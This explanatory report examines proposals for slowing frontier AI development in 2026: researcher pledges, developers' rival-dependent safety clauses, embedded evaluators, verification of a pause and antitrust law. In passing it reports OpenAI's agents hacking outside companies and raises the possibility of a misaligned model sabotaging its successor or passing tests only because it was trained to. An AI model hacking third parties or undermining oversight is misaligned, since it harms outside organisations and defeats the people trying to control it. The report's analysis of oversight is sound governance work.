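*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, applies the same idea to individual researchers. It proposes a pledge to stop work on capabilities for *K* months once *N* employees at each lab have signed, and leaves both numbers open. Signers could switch to safety work, take leave or walk out. The pledge was inspired by a moratorium on "mirror life", a line of synthetic biology that the scientists who pioneered it gave up because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

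The proposal starts with a survey to find out whether any values of *N* and *K* would attract enough people. If so, a website would verify signers' jobs and collect their pledges. The author argued that the project would be useful even if the walkout never happened, because a long list of signers would show governments how worried researchers are, while a very short one would undermine the argument that the industry can regulate itself.

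Researchers who sign this pledge could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The visa risk is serious because about two-thirds of the field's top talent in the United States was educated abroad. Researchers in China could face consequences beyond losing their jobs. The author also saw no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a lab without the employer finding out. Because of these risks, a signature would be better evidence of willingness to stop than a chief executive's remark at Davos.

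But the pledge gives hold-outs even more power than the campaigners' demand does. If too few people sign at any one of the listed labs, nobody has to stop anywhere, and the suggested list includes Alibaba and DeepSeek. The author asked readers whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile.

The July petition gives a rough idea of the likely support. More than a thousand employees signed this public statement about pacing, but it asked only for government help in building the tools for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Signing a petition for better tools also puts nobody's salary at risk, so the number willing to walk out is probably much smaller.

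A walkout might also achieve less each year. One reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author thought labs still needed their researchers but agreed that they might be running out of time to have a major impact. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it.

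## How far do the rival-dependent clauses in developers' own policies bind them?

No developer signed the campaigners' conditional pause, but several had already written conditions about rivals into their own policies. Some of these clauses raise a developer's standards when its rivals are careful or far behind. Others let a developer lower its safeguards when its rivals are careless. As of December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have delayed a model because of a clause that raises standards.

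### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most generous promise of this sort. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

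In principle, this promise avoids the difficulty of deciding who stops first in a conditional pause, because the developer that is behind gives way to the one in front. If all the leading developers made the same promise and agreed on who was ahead, they would end up working on one project.

In practice, OpenAI decides whether a rival is ahead, close to success and well-intentioned. By late 2026 it was at least arguable that a rival was close to success. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that some people expected AI to be training its more powerful successors without human help by the following summer. But OpenAI had published evidence that its own research was speeding up too, so it could easily deny being behind. To apply the promise, it would also have to describe a competitor as value-aligned. The obvious candidate, Anthropic, was founded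 by people who had left OpenAI, in Amodei's case partly out of distrust. OpenAI is not publicly known to have applied the promise to anyone.

### Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has included a clause that works in the opposite direction since April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the reduction publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

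Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon and puts no filter on dangerous questions. Anyone planning an attack would use that model, so OpenAI's stricter filter would annoy legitimate biologists while stopping hardly anyone. This is a reasonable argument for the clause. The requirement to stay more protective also prevents two developers with the same clause from undercutting each other indefinitely, but both could still weaken their safeguards until they are barely stronger than those of a third developer that has none.

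The argument is much weaker for the risk that people lose control of a model. An attacker can switch to the least protected model, but a rival's badly controlled model adds a danger of its own without making OpenAI's model any safer.

Google DeepMind used looser wording in the February 2025 version of its framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. Unlike OpenAI, it did not commit to confirming a rival's conduct or to announcing that it had lowered a standard. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the highest threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offers an attacker the same help, Meta's model may fall below that threshold even if Meta's safeguards have not changed.

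These clauses suit a developer that believes it is in a race, because they let it drop a burdensome safeguard that its rivals have made pointless. They also weaken the promise to stop, which OpenAI, Google and Meta made in Seoul.

### The promise that Anthropic removed

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training, or delay releasing a model, whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels required for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

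The promise did change what Anthropic did before a release. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It could afford them with little trouble. But that same month, just as the security standard for that level began to apply, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that these threats mattered little for the models concerned.

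Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave practical reasons as well as its argument about the race. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuaded few people. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation.

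The highest safety levels posed another problem. Anthropic cited research by the think tank RAND that found security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's own plans are much less demanding than its recommendations for the whole industry. If AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically, the company plans to log all its critical development work, have AI search the logs for threats, and carry out ambitious security research. Under the recommendations, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a top-tier state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its model, and that its own chief executive could not bypass its internal controls. Anthropic's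 old policy required it to meet the required standard or stop. The company now aims for the recommended standard but does not promise to meet it alone.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic replaced part of the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and their main terms have not changed since.

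| | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures | General upleveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt with no more effort |
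| Evidence required | Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Strong evidence about every relevant competitor | Strong evidence about one competitor |
| Who judges | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Duty | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it at least matches those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Make a significant effort to match the safeguard, without necessarily delaying anything |
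| Exit | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic matches its competitors, or one of them no longer meets the standard | Anthropic has made the effort |
| Would it bind in late 2026? | Probably not | No | Probably, for some safeguards |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. That officer and the chief executive decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate and whether its plans can go ahead. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The board can amend any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

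The evidence requirements matter as much as the duties, because they determine what each company must do when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about companies that keep their work secret. It concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment. OpenAI's 2025 clause, by contrast, requires it to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival's are worse.

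### Has Anthropic built a "highly capable" model?

Both duties to delay apply only to highly capable models, so the definition of that term largely determines when the duties can begin. Anthropic has revised it twice. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant capabilities.

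In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the test harder to meet. Anthropic must now observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A model would also meet the test if it could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times their cost.

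Anthropic illustrates the test with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, a gain of 81 times. If a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to 3 times but AI tools kept it at 9, AI would have doubled the rate of progress relative to what would have happened without it. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because progress was no faster than before. The company argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is a fair reason if the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but the change also means that AI could be doing much of Anthropic's research before any duty to delay begins.

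By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was close to the threshold or past it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR used figures in Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that it had not been crossed by July.

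Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. So Anthropic had met the threshold without identifying any existing model as highly capable. The appendix also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which probably includes the ones it expected to build. But Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models these were or when it expected them.

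### Would the scenarios have delayed a model?

Even if Anthropic was about to build a highly capable model, it would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same, which it probably lacked. Hashim and colleagues described OpenAI's evidence of acceleration as similar to Anthropic's, though less alarming. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share filing as a claim that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. If that reading is right, Anthropic can hardly be certain that its rivals are far behind. The scenario could still apply later, because self-improvement is one of the few things that might give a developer a long lead.

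The duty to delay would also weaken as Anthropic carried it out. Suppose Anthropic led by five months, considered anything under two months insignificant, and needed six months of safety work to contain the risk. If it stopped while its rivals kept going, its duty would end after three months, with half the work undone. The commitment therefore requires Anthropic to use its lead for safety work, but not to finish that work. The duty also ends more easily than it begins, because Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead to trigger it but only has to stop believing in the lead to end it.

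The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures was further from applying. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given OpenAI and Google DeepMind middling grades for their frameworks, and OpenAI had disclosed that summer that its agents had hacked outside companies. These facts are far from strong evidence that either company could contain the risk from a future model, though they do not prove that it couldn't. If three rivals were close to a highly capable model, and Anthropic judged each independently, it would have to be about 97% sure of each rival's safety measures to be 90% sure of all three. The condition would be easier to meet if OpenAI were the only rival that close.

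Developers' secrecy makes it harder for them to judge whether their rivals are careful. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had a reasonable motive, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But if OpenAI and Google redacted their evidence in the same way, Anthropic would struggle to find strong evidence that they were careful.

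General upleveling is the most likely of the three clauses to have applied. SaferAI's 2025 scores imply that rivals had written down better practices than Anthropic's in some areas, and a few of these would probably take little effort to copy. Anthropic could reasonably dispute particular examples, because a better written policy doesn't always lead to safer practice. Where the clause does apply, it calls for an effort from Anthropic but doesn't affect the release date.

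The scenarios leave out the situation that Anthropic fears most, in which it is about to build a highly capable model and a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither duty to delay applies. The company seemed to be in roughly this position in November 2026. Since version 3.1, the appendix has made clear that Anthropic may pause even when neither duty applies, and it now adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Amodei went further in his November essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise does not depend on rivals, but it includes no test that an outsider could apply.

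Anthropic used this freedom at the end of the month, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company is not known to have cited Appendix A as the reason.

The other revisions during 2026 dealt more with reporting and oversight than with the duty to delay. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. In May, it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and now considers whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

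### Was the old promise ever unconditional?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee giving a personal view, argues that the company could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily have got a different impression, and expected some to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments".

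A commenter on the post recalled the commitment differently. In several years of discussing the policy with Anthropic employees, the commenter had never heard one describe the commitment as depending on rivals. At most, they had said the company would revise its policy as it learned what worked. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant to make one.

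Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy give each side some support. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the policy's opening summary stated the promise without either exception, and few people outside the company probably took the footnote into account when making plans.

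The footnote also explains only part of what happened in February 2026. Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy because it expected trouble later, and did not claim that a rival had already triggered the exception. This supports the critics' main worry, that a developer can withdraw a promise shortly before it becomes burdensome. Less than nine months after the amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research.

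The damage could extend beyond Anthropic, because a developer that has dropped one promise to pause will find it harder to convince rivals that it would keep another. This also applies to the promises in Appendix A, which the board can amend in the same way.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects, largely correctly, that the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic's executives must still approve relevant releases based on its risk assessments, but outside the scenarios in Appendix A, the policy sets no level of risk at which they must refuse. If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until it matches them, so Mowshowitz is too harsh in suggesting that it may go ahead whenever it has tried and failed to match careful competitors. That suggestion does hold for general upleveling.

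### Is an honest conditional promise better?

Defenders of the change argue that a promise the company would break under pressure is worse than a weaker one it will keep. People may rely on the stronger promise and fail to prepare for the company breaking it. Governments, for instance, might see less need for a law if they thought Anthropic would stop by itself.

This is close to the view of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. GovAI values the new reports for their transparency, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. It hopes those companies will copy the reports, but worries they will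 use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The argument for honesty assumes that Anthropic would have broken the old promise. This is plausible for the highest safety levels, where the required security was not yet possible and complying would have meant stopping for a long time. It is less convincing for a shorter pause. Anthropic held back its releases in November 2026 though no rule required it to, so it could probably have kept a promise to pause for weeks or months when it crossed a threshold. The company replaced an open-ended promise with one that rarely applies, but it could have chosen something in between.

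Anthropic has made some use of its new accountability tools. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for reducing risk, includes deadlines, and the company grades itself against them. One goal was to find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early, after the company compared an automated system's results with the outsiders' results. The deadline may have sped up the work, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. It also describes the roadmap's goals as targets rather than hard commitments.

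METR's review is better evidence for the defenders. METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic's private figures and publicly disagreed with the company about how close it was to the threshold. The review may have contributed to Anthropic's announcement five days later that it had met the threshold, although the company had already warned investors that it might soon meet it. But the announcement appeared in an amendment to a share prospectus, and when Zinner looked for it two days later, neither the company's newsroom nor its policy page mentioned it.

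GovAI's fear about other companies is hard to test because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both added their conditions about rivals in 2025, a year or so before Anthropic dropped its promise. Anthropic's rewrite may still have made such conditions more respectable. Google's newer model reports, which cover some of the same topics as Anthropic's Risk Reports, are a small part of what GovAI hoped for.

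## Can rival developers check on one another and lawfully agree to slow down?

An AI developer can see what its rivals release but very little of what they train or how they use it in-house, so it would struggle to confirm that they had paused. A deal to slow down also has to comply with competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they make, even when they want to prevent a disaster.

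### What a rival can see today

A public release is obvious within hours, and anyone can test whether the model's filters have become weaker. Training is much harder to observe. Satellite images and power connections reveal a large data centre, but its chips could be training a new model or answering customers' questions. Using an unreleased model for AI research is even harder to detect, since it needs no new building or announcement.

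In one real case, the delay was 16 weeks. On 5 November 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July might have crossed the company's threshold for automated research. A delay of that length would be short enough to deter cheating from the first day in the year-long pause described earlier, but too long if three months of secret work could win the race.

The table gives rough estimates for other breaches. Only the four months in the last row come from a real case.

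| Breach of a pause | What outsiders can see | Time to notice from outside | Time to notice with evaluators inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | The release itself | Hours, or weeks if only selected customers get it | Hours |
| Weakening a public model's safeguards | The model's answers to test questions | Days to weeks | Days |
| Starting a large training run | The data centre, but not its work | Months, often until release | Days to weeks |
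| Using an unreleased model for AI research | Almost nothing | Months, or never | Weeks to four months |

### Putting evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to examine a model mostly through external connections, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor before outsiders had tested either model.

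Embedded evaluators work inside the company instead. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them. They were to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same month.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator that September, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). By mid-October it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access too, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according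 to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
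| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic judges | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

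Anthropic's terms have improved quickly. Working for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. An older agreement let Anthropic veto that whole review, but it didn't do so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can now require redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

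OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

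The rule on internal-only models is the most important one for a pause, because a developer that wanted to cheat would use a model it had not released. Transluce cannot publish results about such models. It can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that doesn't reassure Anthropic. METR's work at OpenAI is more promising. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to versions of the model saved during training. An outsider with that access would know the run had taken place.

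*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a narrower effort by Google DeepMind, which ran tests in a cryptographically secure environment meant to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. The tests could help a rival believe a score, but they would not show whether Google had stopped training.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

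Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess, but its arrangement with Accenture shows how hard independence is to achieve. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, according to Stanciuc. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet.

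METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably fail the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, and Gyges is right that the comparison makes the current arrangement look better than it is. American bank examiners work for public agencies. They can legally demand a bank's records, and their agencies can order it to stop a dangerous practice. Even so, the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that supervisors had spotted weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

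A pause needs less from an evaluator than banking supervision does, though. METR cannot stop Anthropic from breaking a promise, but it can report publicly that Anthropic broke one, and a rival could then decide whether to resume development. In this respect METR's arrangement is better than a bank examiner's, because examiners normally keep their findings confidential. If Anthropic ended METR's access, its rivals would learn something from that too, and a pause agreement could treat the loss of access as a breach.

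Amodei proposed in November that the law should include embedded evaluators. Putting them in law could make their access harder to withdraw. Anthropic aims to produce a more detailed proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. A quarterly report could reveal a breach three months late, so a pause would also need immediate alerts.

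### Which promises can an evaluator check?

An evaluator can confirm that a company waited 60 days much more easily than it can confirm that the company's model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, and a model that passes the tests may only have been trained to do well on them. A promise to stop until a model is safe would therefore leave evaluators arguing over what the evidence meant.

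AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, includes rules meant to depend less on judgment. One would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors with inside access would check that the customers were real and that the company was not training new models on their data. At 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, though staff could still make existing models run more efficiently.

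Safety research is harder to separate from work on capabilities. The project proposes reserving perhaps 25% of computing power for safety and requiring companies to publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. A company that used this share to improve its models would be funding research its competitors could copy. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, instead of judging the purpose of every experiment. But a company might keep its best methods out of published research, which would make the safety work less relevant.

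Another proposal would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. A model's age is easy to establish from company records. Auditors would still have to decide which uses count as AI research, but the project considers this doable after some trial and error.

### Checking a pause across borders

DeepSeek is unlikely to let an American non-profit station staff in its offices, and OpenAI is equally unlikely to admit a Chinese inspector. Governments could instead track computer chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised ones. They would declare the data centres that hold these chips, look for undeclared data centres, and check what the declared chips were being used for.

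*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do the last of these. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to confirm that the record matched the snapshots. They could check a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If a forbidden run used 10% of a site's chips, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1%, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for a similar chance.

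Undeclared sites are the weak point, but a small one would take a long time to train a large model. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each managing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. The site would draw only about 14 megawatts, so satellites might miss it, but investigators would have those nine months to find it through sales records, informants or intelligence. Newer chips would shorten the time, and the site could use an existing model to do AI research from its first day.

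Methods for verifying agreements on AI are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that governments could eventually combine. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested at the time. The employees' petition of July 2026 asked the American government to support work on such tools, which suggests they were still missing a year later.

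A pause among American companies could start sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require one with almost no preparation, though preparation would make it work better. The group also argues that a pause would slow China somewhat, because the American models available for Chinese companies to copy or steal would be less advanced. This weakens the argument that a domestic pause would simply hand China the lead, but it is unclear how much of its lead the United States would keep.

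### Why agreeing to slow down can be illegal

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The main legal obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output, whatever its benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a private lawsuit can owe three times the damage it caused, and executives can go to prison for the clearest violations.

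A safety motive may not make an agreement between competitors lawful. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public. Developers who defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

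European law is even more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

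A regulator could well be more lenient with AI developers than with those carmakers, because the developers would be holding back a technology that might cause harm rather than one that would have reduced it. EU law also exempts agreements that bring enough benefit, give consumers a fair share of it, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. A short pause to fix a shared danger might meet the first three conditions. But if every leading developer joined the pause, the last condition would be hard to meet unless they could show that they still competed on price and service.

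### Three ways to slow down together

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each announce a 60-day wait before using a new model to build its successor. If each decided this independently, they have made no agreement, even if one followed the other's example. Parallel promises like these carry the least legal risk.

The antitrust risk grows when each developer's promise depends on the others'. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking each to impose restrictions on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court found an illegal agreement without direct proof that the distributors had talked to each other, because they knew the plan needed joint action and went along with it. A campaigner's letter asking every developer to pause if the others do would be similar, although the campaigner, unlike the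 cinema chain, has no business to protect. A chief executive who publicly offers to stop if rivals stop could also be accused of inviting them to collude. The Federal Trade Commission brought such a case against the truck-rental company U-Haul in 2010, partly over remarks to investors about prices.

This conflicts with the game theory. A promise that takes effect once enough rivals have signed solves the problem of who stops first, but it does so by turning separate promises into an agreement.

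A shared safety standard is usually easier to defend. Companies might agree on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, while each decides when to release its own. American courts normally weigh the benefits and harms of such standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held a maker of steel conduit liable after it helped pack a standards meeting to keep out a rival plastic product. An AI standard would be legally safer if independent experts helped write it and small developers could take part. Testing may delay some releases, but a ban on releasing any model before June would look much more like a limit on output.

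An agreed limit on the pace of development carries the greatest risk. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain work when a model fails. They would notify the other developers, who would pause related work too, and everyone would resume only after adequate safety precautions were in place. The paper considers four versions:

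- each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure;
- developers agree with each other to pause;
- one auditor tests every participant's models, and all pause if any model fails;
- the law requires developers to test and pause.

Alaga and Schuett consider coordinated pausing promising but single out antitrust law as an obstacle. Of their first three versions, the voluntary one is the easiest to defend, if each company really does decide alone. An agreement to pause raises the antitrust problem directly, and hiring a common auditor doesn't remove it.

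A shared auditor can also pass secrets between rivals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If an evaluator privately told one company when the other planned its next training run, that disclosure could help them coordinate. Publishing whether each company has kept its own promise is much safer and gives a rival most of the information it needs.

### How governments can make it lawful

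A law that requires every developer to slow down avoids most of the legal problem, because the companies are obeying a rule instead of making a deal with one another. In the United States, they can lobby for such a law together, since the courts protect joint petitions to government.

Informal encouragement from officials doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that claimed federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up prices. A pledge signed at the White House would not by itself create an exemption.

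Existing law offers two narrower routes. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence purposes. Companies that follow the agreement's terms have a defence against antitrust claims, but the Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would reassure the companies' lawyers, but it would not stop customers or competitors from suing, and it has no force in Europe.

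### How to word the demand

Campaigners can lower the legal risk by addressing each company separately. They can ask a company to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, and to let an outside evaluator confirm the wait. The company can decide to do this alone, whereas asking it to agree with its rivals that they will all wait would require an agreement between competitors. Campaigners can make the same individual request of every developer, as long as each answers for its own reasons and does not consult the others.

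A developer that believes it is in a race may refuse to wait indefinitely while its rivals continue. It could instead promise to wait six months and then review the policy in light of what evaluators have published about the industry. This limits how far it can fall behind, and it doesn't have to offer its rivals a bargain. But the promise gives rivals less assurance than a signed agreement would, because any developer that makes such a promise can change its mind at the review.

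For longer delays, it is better to ask each company to publicly support a law binding all of them. A chief executive who cites competition law as a reason not to coordinate can still support such a law.

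## What came of the developers' own calls to slow down in 2026?

Between June and November 2026, the leaders of the main American AI companies called for slower progress, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House that does not limit how fast they develop AI. OpenAI paused frontier training after its agents hacked outside companies. Anthropic delayed one training run and adopted a short waiting period for new models. By early December, the developers had not agreed on a limit that would bind them all.

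### From a company post to a staff petition

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a post in which it discussed having the option to slow or pause. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned that AI might design and train its own successors within two years. Fudan describes the post as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause, but Anthropic wrote only that it would expect to join a verified pause.

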